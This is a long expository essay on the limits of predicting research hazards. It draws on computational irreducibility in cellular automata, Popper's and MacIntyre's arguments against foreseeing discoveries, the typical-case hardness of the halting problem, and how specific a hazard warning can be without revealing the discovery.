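Some runs of a universal system are easy to predict. For example, if Rule 110 starts from an all-white row, every later row is white. Universality alone implies nothing about speed, because one machine might simulate another extremely slowly.

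In 2006, Turlough Neary and Damien Woods showed that Rule 110 can imitate other computers with only a moderate slowdown, and that predicting it is therefore P-complete. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps bounded by some fixed power of the input's length, and the P-complete problems are the hardest of these to speed up by dividing the work. If many processors working in parallel could predict Rule 110 drastically faster, they could do the same for every problem in P. Most computer scientists doubt that this is possible, but nobody has proved it impossible.

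Together, the moderate slowdown and the time hierarchy theorem exclude a shortcut as good as Rule 90's. If, for every starting row, the work of predicting step T grew only with the number of digits in T, we could predict every program that quickly by encoding it in a row. The program d shows that we can't. This argument doesn't exclude smaller savings, or a shortcut for particular starting rows, such as a single black cell. It remains a conjecture that Rule 110 is irreducible in Wolfram's sense.

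### A definition that someone could prove something about

Zwirn and Delahaye explain why it is too strict to call a process irreducible only if the sole way to its nth state is through all the earlier ones. Suppose somebody runs Rule 30 with black and white exchanged throughout, then swaps the colours back at the end. The calculation need not pass through any of Rule 30's own rows before the last. Rule 30 would therefore be reducible under the strict definition, even though the calculation saves no work.

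Their own definition allows for paths that stay close to the original. Let f(n) be the state after n steps.

- An enumerating machine for f takes n as its input and writes out f(1), f(2) and so on in order until it reaches f(n). Let T(n) be the time that the fastest such machine takes.
- A machine approximates an enumerating machine if it writes out a series of results r₁, r₂, …, rₙ, and a fixed converter can turn each rᵢ into f(i) in much less time than T(i)/i, the average time per state.
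- The function f is irreducible if every machine that computes f approximates an enumerating machine.

With the negative of Rule 30, each rᵢ is a row with the colours swapped and the converter swaps them back.

Zwirn and Delahaye then prove that no machine can compute an irreducible function f faster than the fastest enumerating machine, up to a constant factor. Because f is irreducible, any machine M that computes it produces the results r₁ to rₙ along the way. Running the converter on each of them turns M into an enumerating machine and adds little to its running time. The resulting machine cannot be faster than the fastest enumerating machine, so M cannot be either, up to a constant factor.

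Zwirn (2013), in *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy*, had to loosen the limit on the converter's running time because the converter needs at least enough time to write out its result. At step n, a row of Rule 30 has 2n + 1 cells, while the average time per row is only proportional to n. The revised definition therefore lets the converter take time proportional to that average.

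He also distinguished two strengths of irreducibility. A function is strongly irreducible if, for every n, computing its value requires going through the earlier states, and simply irreducible if this is true for infinitely many n. For example, if f is strongly irreducible, and g has f(1), f(2), f(3) and so on as its odd-numbered values and 1 as every even-numbered value, then g is irreducible, although anyone can predict half of its values instantly. So an irreducible process can be very easy to predict at some times.

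The phrase "up to a constant factor" allows savings that could be useful. For most functions, a Turing machine with a larger alphabet can do the same job in a hundredth of the steps, so no theorem about Turing machines can rule out savings of that size. If the same held for research, a hundredfold saving would let somebody predict the outcome of a ten-year programme in about five weeks.

Like undecidability, irreducibility does not apply to a single result. The definition covers only functions with infinitely many values, because the fastest program for a single answer is always one that just prints it. Whether a given experiment would produce a more transmissible virus is a single fact, so strictly speaking it is neither reducible nor irreducible, however much work it takes to learn.

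Nobody has proved that any function meets the definition, and Zwirn (2023), in *Explaining Emergence*, calls the existence of irreducible functions an open mathematical problem. The list of candidates that Zwirn and Delahaye gave in 2011 suggests that irreducibility is hard to recognise. One candidate was 2ⁿ in decimal notation, but squaring 2⁵⁰ gives 2¹⁰⁰ without computing most of the powers in between. Zwirn makes the same observation about powers of 3 in his 2013 paper. Another candidate was the nth prime number, but since the nineteenth century mathematicians have had ways to count the primes below a given number without finding each one. Modern versions of these methods locate the nth prime in far fewer steps than it takes to list the primes before it. Rule 30 and Rule 110 were also on the list, and nobody has yet found a comparable shortcut for either.

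### Attempts to outrun a computation

Without a proof of irreducibility, the evidence comes from trying to find shortcuts. Zenil and colleagues tried this on Turing machines with three internal states and two symbols. They ran each machine on the inputs 0 to 20, with a limit of 1,000 steps, and selected 1,684 machines whose results had gaps. A program then looked for formulas that fitted the existing results and used those formulas to fill the gaps. A prediction counted as correct only if it also gave the right running time and amount of tape.

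After one round of improvements, the program failed on only eight machines, or 0.47%. Almost all of these computations therefore had a shortcut, although machines this small mostly do simple things. The eight machines it failed on were the ones that ran longest, one of them for 894 million steps, and a shortcut would have saved the most work on these.

A formula can also fit well and then go wrong. In a second experiment, with four-state machines, the program's formula for one series of running times gave sixteen correct values, then predicted 45,925 when the actual time was 43,739.

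In his 2024 essay, Wolfram describes a similar test with a neural network. He trained it on 32 million examples of a cellular automaton 64 cells wide, then showed it the first half of a pattern and had it predict the rest. It did well where the pattern was simple and was only vaguely right where the pattern was complicated. Wolfram attributes such failures to irreducibility. But this was a single small network, with about 800,000 parameters, so its failure is weak evidence that no shortcut exists. The results fit his expectation that machine learning gets things roughly right but misses the details. For some questions, a roughly right answer may be enough.

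### Predicting less than everything

Tabatabaei Ghomi argues that irreducibility rules out prediction only if we demand that it work in every case, arbitrarily far ahead, or in complete detail, a standard no science meets. His example for distance is bacteria that divide once per generation. Adding the new bacteria one at a time takes 2ⁿ − 1 additions to reach generation n, whereas doubling the total takes n steps. Yet an inefficient doubling program can be slower than the one-at-a-time method until about the tenth generation. Theorems about how running time grows hold for large n, so they may not apply to the near-term predictions people often want.

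The level of detail in a prediction matters even more. Tabatabaei Ghomi contrasts a pendulum, whose position at any time follows from a formula, with the ball in a pinball machine, whose position has no known formula. Nobody can predict where the ball will be in twenty seconds, but everyone knows it will end up at the bottom. Where the ball ends up is a coarse question, meaning one about a summary of a system's state rather than every detail.

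The physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld made this idea precise for cellular automata in 2004 and 2006. They merged neighbouring cells into blocks, gave each block a single colour and looked for a simpler rule that described how the blocks change. They found such rules even for some automata that appear to be irreducible. Tabatabaei Ghomi reports that this method can turn Rule 110 into Rule 0, which makes every cell white at the first step.

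A small example shows how a universal automaton can reduce to a trivial one. Rule 110 never produces the pattern 01010, because five adjacent cells depend on the seven above them, and none of the 2⁷ = 128 ways to colour those seven gives 01010. If we divide the row into blocks of five and colour a block black when it reads 01010 and white otherwise, every block is white from the first step onwards.

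So if 01010 were the only harmful pattern, we could certify in advance that any run of Rule 110 was safe, provided its starting row did not contain 01010. This doesn't conflict with the undecidability results, which concern other questions about Rule 110. The certificate would not help anyone worried about a different pattern.

Tabatabaei Ghomi goes further and claims that irreducibility always disappears in a coarse view. Rule 30 is a problem for this claim. Zwirn notes that it seems impossible to simplify by merging cells, and Zenil and colleagues found that the method reveals little about it. The trick with forbidden patterns certainly fails, because Rule 30 has none. By its table, a cell's new colour, its old colour and the old colour of its right-hand neighbour determine the old colour of its left-hand neighbour. For any pattern, we can therefore choose the two rightmost cells above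 it freely and fill in the others from right to left to get a row that produces it.

Some questions about Rule 30 remain easy. A black cell can affect only its immediate neighbours in the next row, so black spreads by at most one cell per step. If the pattern starts from a single black cell, a cell 1,001 places from the centre is certain to be still white after 1,000 steps. A bounding argument like this establishes a limit without predicting what happens inside it. Wolfram made a similar concession about the long-run disorder of complicated automata in a 1984 passage quoted by Tabatabaei Ghomi. He thought that no finite procedure could compute this disorder to arbitrary precision, but that "bounds on it could be given".

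Practical tasks can also require only a coarse prediction. Wolfram suggests that neural networks succeed at predicting how proteins fold partly because biologists want the molecule's general shape, not the exact position of every atom.

### Coarse questions that have no shortcut

A question with a short answer can still be hard. Whether the program d does harm within the limit is a yes-or-no question, but a checker that is right about every program must spend about as long on it as the limit allows. In Conway's Game of Life, a cellular automaton on a two-dimensional grid, cells live or die according to how many living neighbours they have. Whether a starting pattern will eventually die out is also a yes-or-no question, and Zwirn notes that no procedure can answer it for every pattern. Totals can be hard to compute as well. If we number the starting patterns and ask how many of the first n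 are still alive after n steps, Zwirn thinks we probably have to run all n.

A coarse question tends to have a shortcut when most of the details don't affect the answer, as with the pinball, or when the rules limit every possible outcome, as with the spread of Rule 30. It usually has none when a single detail can change the answer. Someone who guesses that about half the cells in a random-looking row are black will probably be nearly right. But to say whether the number of black cells is odd, they need the colour of every cell, unless they know something special about the rule.

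People also cannot always choose easy questions. Wolfram points out that some aspects of the weather may be quite predictable, but if tomorrow's rain is not one of them, the only way to find out whether it will rain is an explicit calculation, which may be impractically long.

A trend that has held for a long time can also end without warning, as Langton's ant shows. An imaginary ant walks on a grid of white squares. It turns left on a white square and right on a black one, then changes the square's colour and moves forward one square. For about 10,000 steps its path looks random. Then it starts to build a straight road, repeating a pattern of 104 steps forever. Someone who had watched only the first 9,000 steps would expect the disorder to continue, but by step 12,000 they could use simple arithmetic to work out where the ant will be after a billion steps.

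## Predicting a discovery before anyone has made it

Undecidability and irreducibility apply to research only if research is enough like a program. The philosopher Karl Popper argued that anyone who could say today what researchers will discover tomorrow would already have discovered it. His argument doesn't depend on research resembling a program or on any theory of computation.

### Popper's five steps

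Popper was attacking historicism, his name for the view that scientific laws of history let us foretell its next stages. Marxism was one of his main examples. The blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* sets out the argument from his 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*:

1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences human history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
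3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. So no scientific theory of historical development can serve as a basis for prediction.
5. Historicism therefore aims at something impossible.

Only step 2 matters for research, since knowledge is much of what research yields. Popper found this step convincing in itself, because "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow." In the blog post's example, if somebody in 1957 had clearly understood what the internet would be and how it would work, that understanding would have been part of the knowledge of 1957.

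Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that step 2 is true only by definition. Popper defines future knowledge as what people will know later but do not know now, so nobody knows it now. Similarly, a professor can tell a class that they don't know the answers to the questions they can't answer, but this doesn't show that the exam contains any such questions. The article grants that discoveries have often surprised people and probably will again, but this is a conjecture from experience, whereas Popper claimed to have a logical argument.

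There is also a gap between knowing a result and expecting it. Nobody can come to know a claim c unless c is true, so

P(c) ≥ P(people will come to know c).

If a forecaster is certain that chemists will discover that a compound is toxic, she must also be certain that it is toxic, and if she has good grounds for that certainty, she already knows it, as Popper argued. This argument rules out certainty about a discovery, but a forecaster can still give it a probability. If she puts the chance of the discovery at 60%, she only has to think it at least 60% likely that the compound is toxic, which is well short of knowing it. She can also be nearly sure that the chemists will find out whether it is toxic without favouring either answer.

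Philosophers have disputed the argument for decades. Peter Urbach asked in the title of a 1978 paper whether any of Popper's arguments against historicism is valid, and he returned to the subject in 1985. Eerik Lagerspetz, in *Predictability and the Growth of Knowledge* (2004), reconstructs the argument and defends it against some of its critics, but concludes that the argument itself rests on a weak form of historicism. This seems plausible because step 1 generalises about what drives history, and Popper needs that generalisation to hold in the future too.

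Rosenberg (1993), in *Scientific innovation and the limits of social scientific prediction*, holds that additions to scientific knowledge must pass tests of predictive success. By that standard, unforeseen inventions are a serious problem for a science of society, because any of them might make its forecasts wrong. A committee reviewing one experiment has an easier task, because it does not have to foresee every other discovery of the next fifty years.

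Popper limited his conclusion, and thought that economists, for example, could still predict that certain developments would follow under certain conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that he distinguished conditional predictions ("if X happens, Y will happen") from unconditional prophecies ("Y will happen"). In his view, astronomers can prophesy eclipses only because the solar system is isolated and repeats itself, and neither is true of human society. A reviewer deciding whether to allow an experiment needs only a conditional prediction about what would happen if somebody did it.

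### Predicting one's own results

Popper accepted that his defence of step 2 was not a proof. He claimed to have proved elsewhere that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. He published that argument in 1982 in *The Open Universe*, a book against determinism.

In the book, Popper argues mainly against the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who imagined an intelligence that could calculate the whole future because it knew every law of physics and the exact present state of the universe. According to the biologist John Maynard Smith's review in the London Review of Books, Popper replies that we can never measure the present exactly, and that nobody can say in general how accurate a measurement must be to give a forecast of a chosen accuracy, because tiny differences can grow without limit. Popper added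 that no calculator can predict its own future with certainty.

*Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability* (Rummens and Cuypers, 2009) summarises three arguments for this last claim from a 1950 paper by Popper. Two of them concern information. A physical predictor supposedly cannot describe its own act of describing, or hold enough information about itself to predict accurately. The predictor is like a clerk who must list everything in an office, including every entry in the list.

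This regress is less serious than it looks, because programmers have written short programs that print their own complete text. Time is a bigger obstacle. A machine could predict its own answer by simulating itself, but without a shortcut the simulation would take at least as long as computing the answer directly.

Popper's remaining argument uses Kurt Gödel's result that a consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Popper suggested that a computer cannot predict whether it will later be able to answer a question about the consistency of the information it holds at that time. Rummens and Cuypers reply that an engineer could build a predictor that returns an error message whenever it is asked a mathematical question, which would make its response predictable. They add that Popper seems to have admitted that his arguments were not fully convincing.

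Even a sound proof would leave many predictions possible. Like the programs that defeat a checker by consulting it, such a proof would show only that a predictor must fail in some cases. People often predict their own results correctly. For example, a surveyor knows before she measures the three angles of a triangular field that they will add up to about 180 degrees.

### Inventing the wheel by predicting it

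In 1981 the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre gave a version of the argument based on an example he credits to Popper. In the Old Stone Age, one person tells another that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. The other asks what a wheel is. The first struggles to describe a rim, spokes, a hub and an axle, then realises that nobody is going to invent the wheel, because he has just done so. MacIntyre concludes that the idea of predicting a radically new concept is incoherent.

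Assigning probabilities doesn't help here as it did against Popper's argument. A forecaster who gives the wheel a 60% chance of being invented within ten years still needs the concept of a wheel to state the forecast.

The argument depends on the word "radically". Jules Verne wrote about flying machines before anyone built an aeroplane, but MacIntyre considers the flying machine a new concept rather than a radically new one, because anyone who knows what a bird is and what a machine is can combine the two. He also denies that Verne made a prediction in the relevant sense, since he counts only forecasts with rational grounds.

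The line between combining existing ideas and radical novelty is hard to draw. Someone who has watched a log roll downhill could perhaps come up with the wheel by imagining a slice of the log turning on a stick. If our only evidence that a concept was radically new is that nobody predicted it, the argument that such concepts can't be predicted is circular. Quantum mechanics, which MacIntyre also mentions, is a more convincing example of radical novelty than the wheel.

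His argument also applies better to concepts than to experimental results, because someone can fully describe a possible result without knowing whether it is true. The Stone Age inventor can describe a wheel without knowing whether it will carry a load, and a virologist can write out an altered genetic sequence in full without knowing whether the altered virus would spread.

MacIntyre considers the objection that if nobody can predict radical innovations, nobody can rule out that some genius will invent a way to predict them. He admits that he has no proof against this and says only that he cannot make sense of the proposal. His limit on prediction is therefore weaker than the undecidability of the halting problem, which is a theorem.

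MacIntyre's second argument, which is based on logic, fails. Alonzo Church proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every formula in a system rich enough to express arithmetic, whether the formula is provable. MacIntyre imagines a program that names some of the unproved formulas that mathematicians will prove in the next ten years, and claims that it would need the procedure Church showed to be impossible. But the program has to name only some provable formulas, which it could do by generating proofs one after another and listing what they prove. This would amount to doing the mathematics, which is the point MacIntyre made about the wheel, but Church's theorem does not rule it out. The theorem also does not rule out a program that makes good but fallible guesses based on the kinds of conjecture mathematicians have proved before.

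### Predictors outside the laboratory

Perhaps someone outside the research group could predict its results. Rummens and Cuypers examine a similar idea for a universe in which earlier events determine all later ones. They distinguish an external predictor, who observes the universe from outside, from an embedded predictor, who is part of it.

Suppose that an embedded predictor has to write down in advance whether a voter will choose 0 or 1 in a referendum. Let P be the prediction and A the vote, so that a correct prediction requires P = A. The voter sees the prediction and always does the opposite:

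A = not-P, and therefore P = not-P.

No value of P satisfies this equation, so any prediction the voter sees is wrong. More information or a faster computer would not help. The voter doesn't need free will, since a machine that prints 1 when it receives 0, and 0 when it receives 1, would do the same. An external predictor can be right because the voter never learns of its prediction. If the embedded predictor writes down 0, the external one can predict both the 0 and the vote of 1.

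An outside forecaster of research can likewise be right as long as the researchers don't hear the forecast. If they hear that they will make a dangerous virus next year and cancel the project, the forecast turns out to be wrong, which may be what the forecaster wanted. But a forecast that a particular change would make the virus spread faster remains true or false whatever they decide. Rummens and Cuypers similarly point out that calculating Jupiter's orbit has some gravitational effect on the planet, but astronomers can safely ignore it.

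Conditional predictions also deal with another of MacIntyre's worries. He argues that observers cannot predict decisions they have not yet made, so they cannot predict other people's actions that depend on those decisions. Until a funder decides whether to pay for a laboratory's work, for example, it cannot say what the laboratory will find next year. But it can ask what the laboratory would find with and without the money.

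Being outside the laboratory helps a forecaster less in avoiding knowledge hazard. If the forecaster tells the researchers exactly which change they would have discovered in three years, they learn it three years early. A secret forecast can also leak, just as the results of a simulation can. Popper's claim was about what a whole society can know in advance, and the forecaster belongs to that society.

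### Content and effect

People can predict a good deal about a discovery before anyone makes it. In 1871 the Russian chemist Dmitri Mendeleev left a gap below aluminium in his periodic table and predicted that the missing element would have an atomic weight of about 68, a density about six times that of water and a low melting point. Four years later, Paul-Émile Lecoq de Boisbaudran discovered gallium, which has an atomic weight of 69.7 and melts in a warm hand. He first measured its density as 4.7. Mendeleev wrote that it should be about 5.9, and a purer sample gave that figure.

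Astronomers had similarly predicted the existence of Neptune. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Adams and Leverrier used irregularities in the orbit of Uranus to calculate where an unknown planet must be, and the Berlin observatory found it there.

Neither prediction needed a radically new concept. Mendeleev knew what an element was and knew the neighbours of the missing one, and the astronomers knew what a planet was. But when chemists discovered argon in 1894, Mendeleev's table had no column for it or its relatives, and at first he doubted that it was an element.

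Mathematicians can state a conjecture exactly long before anyone has the concepts needed to prove it. Pierre de Fermat claimed in about 1637 that no positive whole numbers satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995 that relied on mathematics unknown in Fermat's time, so mathematicians in 1637 could hardly have foreseen it.

A hazard can likewise be described by its content, such as the genetic sequence of a virus, or by its effect, such as the virus's ability to make a vaccine ineffective. Most of the effects that people fear, including disease, poisoning and explosions, have long been familiar. The outcomes listed in the US research policy are also effects, and a reviewer can look for them without knowing how they would be produced.

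The atomic bomb is an example of a danger foreseen by its effect. By the early twentieth century physicists had found that radium gives off far more energy, weight for weight, than any chemical reaction. In his 1914 novel *The World Set Free*, H. G. Wells described aircraft dropping "atomic bombs", 24 years before chemists in Berlin split the uranium nucleus. He got the mechanism wrong, since his bombs go on exploding for days, and he had no good grounds for saying when, or whether, anyone would find a way to release the energy quickly. But he could see that such a discovery would make a terrible weapon.

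In the case of X-rays, the missing concept was also needed to see where the danger lay. For decades physicists had passed electricity through glass tubes with most of the air pumped out. In 1895 Wilhelm Röntgen discovered that such a tube gave off invisible rays that went through flesh, and within months people were reporting burns. A safety reviewer in 1890 could have written "possible unknown injury to the operator", but that warning would have applied to every other instrument in the building. The reviewer could have named burns as an injury but had no reason to expect them from this tube in particular.

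A forecaster can therefore foresee the effect of a hazard if existing knowledge connects that effect to the work. Without that connection, the forecaster can only list general kinds of harm. How often forecasters with such knowledge get the odds right has to be measured, and neither Popper's argument nor MacIntyre's can settle it.

### How specific a warning can be

A more specific warning is more useful, but it also reveals more of the discovery. Suppose a million changes to a virus are possible and exactly one would defeat a vaccine. Testing them one at a time in random order would take about 500,000 tests on average, or about 960 years at ten tests a week.

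| Warning | Changes left to test | Average time at ten tests a week |
|---|---|---|
| Some change would defeat the vaccine | 1,000,000 | About 960 years |
| The change is in a named group of 1,000 | 1,000 | About 50 weeks |
| This particular change would do it | 1 | Less than a week |

Only the last warning reveals the discovery, but the second already eliminates 99.9% of the search. Even the first shows people that the search can succeed, so someone who would otherwise have given up might continue.

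These numbers apply if nobody has a better method than testing changes at random. An expert who can already guess which 1,000 changes are worth trying learns little from the second warning, but a less skilled person learns a lot.

How much a useful warning reveals also depends on the kind of discovery. If the content is long and detailed, like a genetic sequence, a description of its effect leaves out nearly all of it. The team with the new botulinum toxin could report its apparent effect without publishing the sequence. But when a discovery is mainly an idea, a useful warning may reveal almost everything. The Stone Age forecaster could safely warn that somebody might find an easier way to move heavy loads, but this would not tell anyone which experiments to avoid. If he added that the method used a disc turning on a stick, he would be describing the wheel itself.

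A ban can also reveal what it is meant to prevent. If a funder bans only the one change that would defeat the vaccine, anyone who reads the ban learns which change to make. The funder could instead ban all 1,000 changes in the group without explaining why, so that readers would still have to search for the dangerous one, but this would also rule out 999 harmless experiments.

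## Where a line of research differs from a computer program

The arguments from undecidability and irreducibility depend on comparing a line of research to a computer program, while Popper's and MacIntyre's arguments do not. A line of research differs from a program in several ways, some of which make a danger harder to predict and others easier.

### A plan with unlisted inputs

A program's text, its input and the machine it runs on determine its outcome, so anyone who has all three only has to compute it. Pérez-Acle's proofs concern a gatekeeper in this position, who knows the rule, can read the code and has unlimited time. He describes the remaining obstacle as computational, not informational. Zenil and colleagues similarly treat irreducibility as a feature of a process with a fixed starting point, independent of anything from outside.

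A research plan might read "grow bacteria from this soil on a plate with an antibiotic, and identify whatever survives". Nobody could work out the result from the plan, however long they computed, because it doesn't list the bacteria in the soil. The plan may also change, because if something odd survives, the group will probably drop its other work to study it.

The text of the Goldbach program contains everything that determines whether it does harm, but nobody has managed the computation. Undecidability concerns this kind of difficulty. Much of what researchers don't know at the start of a project is more like the temperature in a program that reads a thermometer and does harm above 40 degrees. Predicting what that program will do takes almost no computation, but it requires knowing the temperature, which isn't in the program's text. In such cases, a cheap measurement may help where a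 faster computer would not.

Someone who regards nature as a computation could reply that the laws of physics are the program and the soil is part of its input. The program's text would then be complete, but nobody has a copy of the input, so a reviewer would still lack the information needed to begin the computation.

Unlisted inputs therefore mostly make prediction harder. A reviewer can sometimes deal with them by asking what would happen for every possible input. If the laboratory sterilises every plate at the end of the experiment, nothing that grew on them leaves alive, whatever it was. This bounding argument covers some of the accident hazard, as long as the steriliser works and people use it. It doesn't cover knowledge hazard, because the recorded findings remain after the plates are sterilised.

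### How hard typical programs are

The impossibility theorems concern the worst case. They show that every checker fails on some programs, but not how often such programs come up. Several researchers have tried to work out what share of programs is hard, and the answer depends heavily on which programs they count.

Hamkins and Miasnikov (2013), in *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one*, proved that a simple procedure decides halting for almost all programs of one kind of Turing machine. The machine has n states and a tape that has a left edge and extends forever to the right. For each state and each symbol (0 or 1) under the machine's head, the program specifies a symbol to write, a direction to move, and either a new state or a halt. A program therefore has 2n instructions with 4(n + 1) options each, which gives (4(n + 1))²ⁿ possible programs. The procedure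 runs a program for at most n steps and checks whether it halts or the head moves off the left edge before the machine returns to an earlier state.

1. If n is large, the first steps of a random program nearly always lead to states that the machine has not been in before.
2. The instruction for a new state is as likely to move the head left as right, so the head wanders as if it were following coin tosses.
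3. By a classic result of the mathematician George Pólya, such a walk reaches the edge and goes over it with probability 1. The head then falls off the tape, which ends the computation.

For example, with a million states, the chance of repeating a state in the first 100 steps is about 0.5%, and a random walk of 100 steps moves past the edge about 92% of the time. Running these programs for 100 steps would therefore settle roughly nine in ten of them.

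The problem is easy here because almost every program falls off the tape before it does anything interesting. The proof doesn't work for a tape without an edge, an equally common model, and Hamkins and Miasnikov admit that this is unsatisfactory. The question was still open for those tapes when Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen reviewed such results in *Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited* (2015). A much weaker result holds for both kinds of tape. About 13.5% of programs (1/e²) contain no instruction to halt, so it is easy to tell that they never will.

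Valmari (2013), in *Asymptotic Proportion of Hard Instances of the Halting Problem*, calls this "an anomaly stealing the result". He imagines a version of C++ in which a program halts at once unless the first half of its text is blank. People could still write any C++ program in it by adding spaces at the front. But almost all programs in this language halt at once, so a checker can be right about almost all of them and still be useless for the programs people would want to write.

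Calude and Desfontaines (2015), in *Universality and Almost Decidability*, show that the numbering of the programs can determine whether any procedure decides almost all cases of the halting problem. "Almost all" means a share that approaches 100% as the list gets longer. One numbering puts program y at position y² and a program that halts at once at every other position. Only 1,000 of the first million positions are squares, so almost every case is trivial. Another numbering puts program 1 at every odd position, program 2 at every position divisible by 2 but not by 4, program 3 at every position divisible by 4 but not by 8, and so on. Program 1 then fills half the positions, program 2 a quarter and program 3 an eighth. A procedure that decided almost all positions on this list would have to cover at least one copy of every program. We could then decide whether any program halts by looking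 for a copy that the procedure covers. Because the halting problem is undecidable, no such procedure exists. Even so, a table with the right answers for the first ten programs would decide more than 99.9% of the positions.

### Hard cases that never die out

Bienvenu and colleagues study optimal languages, in which the shortest program for any result is at most a fixed amount longer than in any other language. They prove that in these languages, every checker fails on a share of programs that stays above some positive limit as programs get longer.

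Let H be the number of halting programs with at most n bits. Specifying H takes about n bits, even for someone who knows n. Suppose a checker fails on only 2ⁿ⁻ᵈ of these programs. Counting its "yes" answers would give a number within about 2ⁿ⁻ᵈ of H, and roughly n − d more bits would correct the count. This would describe H in about d fewer bits than it needs. So d cannot grow without limit, and the share of failures, about 2⁻ᵈ, cannot shrink to zero.

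Valmari proves something similar for C++ programs that contain no comments and read their input from a file. His proof guarantees that, for every checker, at least 1/(2 × 256ˢ⁺¹) of the cases are hard at infinitely many sizes, where s is the length of a certain program in the proof. If that program has 1,000 characters, the guaranteed share is about one in 10²⁴¹¹. Hard cases therefore keep occurring at ever larger sizes, but as far as this proof shows, they could be so rare that nobody ever comes across one.

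### Programs that are still running

In *Most Programs Stop Quickly or Never Halt*, Calude and Stay calculate, for any k, a time limit after which a program that is still running has a chance of less than 1 in 2ᵏ of ever halting. They assume a computable probability distribution over running times. In any such distribution, very long times have a small total probability, so the result follows mostly from this assumption.

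They defend the assumption with an argument about descriptions. A program, together with an instruction to count its steps, describes the time at which it stops. A short program therefore can't stop at a very late time that has no short description, and most late times have none. However, there are only 2ᴺ programs of N bits, so they stop at no more than 2ᴺ different times. These times must be thinly spread over an infinite future, but that doesn't make a given program unlikely to stop at one of them.

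The time limit is also far too long to be practical. On one machine, a program that tests Goldbach's conjecture is 3,484 bits long. It would have to run for more than 2⁶⁹⁶⁹ steps, a number with about 2,100 digits, before Calude and Stay's argument about descriptions applied to it. They add that the choice of machine matters here too, because someone could build a machine on which a one-digit program tests a famous conjecture.

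### A count of random programs

Pérez-Acle drew 200,000 random programs at each of eleven lengths between 4 and 24 instructions, 2.2 million in all, and checked them for the forbidden act. About 1.6% were unsafe. Among the unsafe programs of length 24, a test of 8 steps missed 30.2%, one of 16 steps missed 2.9% and one of 32 steps missed 0.2%. No test of 128 steps or more missed an unsafe program of any length. He concludes that the obstacle arises with adversarially chosen programs rather than typical ones.

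These figures depend on how he sampled. He gave every sequence of instructions the same chance, so the programs had no purpose, and a different mix would have given different rates. He also excluded programs whose behaviour his methods couldn't settle, and these could well include programs that do harm only after a very long run. The 8-step test missed nothing at length 4, but a test that is long enough for short programs may be too short for longer ones.

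For some rules, a longer test doesn't help. When the rule was to keep a secret, tests of 64 steps or more wrongly refused up to 0.37% of the harmless programs at a given length. In the longest tests, every wrongly refused program published the same endless sequence in both runs but at different speeds, so the two records differed whenever the test stopped.

None of these percentages applies to research. Nobody has a list of all possible lines of research to draw from at random, and the share of dangerous ones would depend on the list, just as the share of hard programs depends on the programming language. But the results show that undecidability alone is no reason to expect the next case to be hard.

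### Odds are enough for a decision

The theorems rule out certainty in every case, but people deciding whether to run a program can act on probabilities. Suppose that running a safe program gains 1 unit and running a harmful one loses 1,000. Running it is worthwhile on average if the chance of harm is below about 0.1%. If 1.6% of programs are harmful and an 8-step test misses 30.2% of those, the chance that a program is harmful after passing the test is

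(0.016 × 0.302) / (0.016 × 0.302 + 0.984) ≈ 0.49%.

| Test passed | Chance that the program is harmful | Average result of running it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6% | −15 |
| 8 steps | 0.49% | −3.9 |
| 16 steps | 0.05% | +0.5 |
| 32 steps | 0.003% | +0.97 |

A test of 16 steps is enough to change the decision, although it proves nothing about any particular program.

This works less well when the possible harm is enormous. If a harmful program did a million units of harm, the chance of harm would have to be below one in a million. Pérez-Acle had only about 3,000 unsafe programs of each length, so a test that caught all of them could still miss one in a thousand unsafe programs in general, leaving a chance of harm of about 16 in a million.

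The theorems still hold if the checker can toss coins. Pérez-Acle points out that a checker with at least a two-thirds chance of being right about each program could be turned into one that is always right, by working through the possible sequences of tosses until more than half of the probability fell on one answer. Bienvenu and colleagues prove that in an optimal language, checkers that toss coins also fail on a share of programs that never shrinks to zero.

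We can calculate the odds in the table because we know how often harmful programs occur in the sample. A reviewer has no such record for a project unlike any earlier one, and so has less basis for estimating its odds. Calude and Desfontaines describe a similar difficulty with the programs that remain after a procedure has decided almost all of them. The remaining programs that halt and those that run forever each make up a vanishing share of all programs, so these proportions don't help us guess whether a given one will halt.

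### The same finding in different hands

Whether a program has a behavioural property depends on the program alone, but the harm a finding can do also depends on what it costs to use, what defences exist and who has access to it. Pérez-Acle cautions that the forbidden operation in his proofs is a specified event and "not a model of harm".

In 1977 the US government adopted an encryption standard, DES, with 2⁵⁶ possible keys. Cryptographers knew that trying every key would break it. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman estimated that a machine able to do this in a day would cost about $20 million. By 1998 far more people could afford to use the same method. That year the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a campaign group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a key in under three days.

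The consequences of a finding can depend more on how many groups can use it than on its content. Suppose 100 groups can use a harmful method and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of trying it in a given year. The chance that at least one tries it that year is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰, or about 1%. If the method becomes cheap enough for 100,000 groups to use, the chance rises above 99.99%.

To judge knowledge hazard, a reviewer has to forecast prices, defences and other people's intentions as well as the result. This makes prediction harder, but it also weakens the claim that doing the research reveals the danger. Researchers who finish the work will know the method, but not who will be able to afford it in twenty years.

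Someone could also put the prices, defences and people into the program, which would make danger a behavioural property again. The program would then have to describe a whole society, and even more of its inputs would be missing than in the soil experiment.

People can reduce a danger without predicting the finding that creates it. For instance, a government that controls the sale of a key material makes many harmful methods harder to use, including some that nobody has discovered yet.

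### More than one way to learn a fact

A program with a given input has one run, and whether it does harm is a fact about that run. People can sometimes learn the fact without running the program, but they can't rely on finding a way to do so. For example, a proof of Goldbach's conjecture would show that a program searching for a counterexample will never find one. People can usually learn a fact about nature from several kinds of evidence. Chemists who suspect that a new compound is explosive can test this without making it in bulk, by calculating how much energy it would release, comparing it with similar compounds or dropping a weight on a few milligrams. A proof that some process is irreducible would limit how fast anyone could compute that process, but it would not rule out learning the same fact from a different process.

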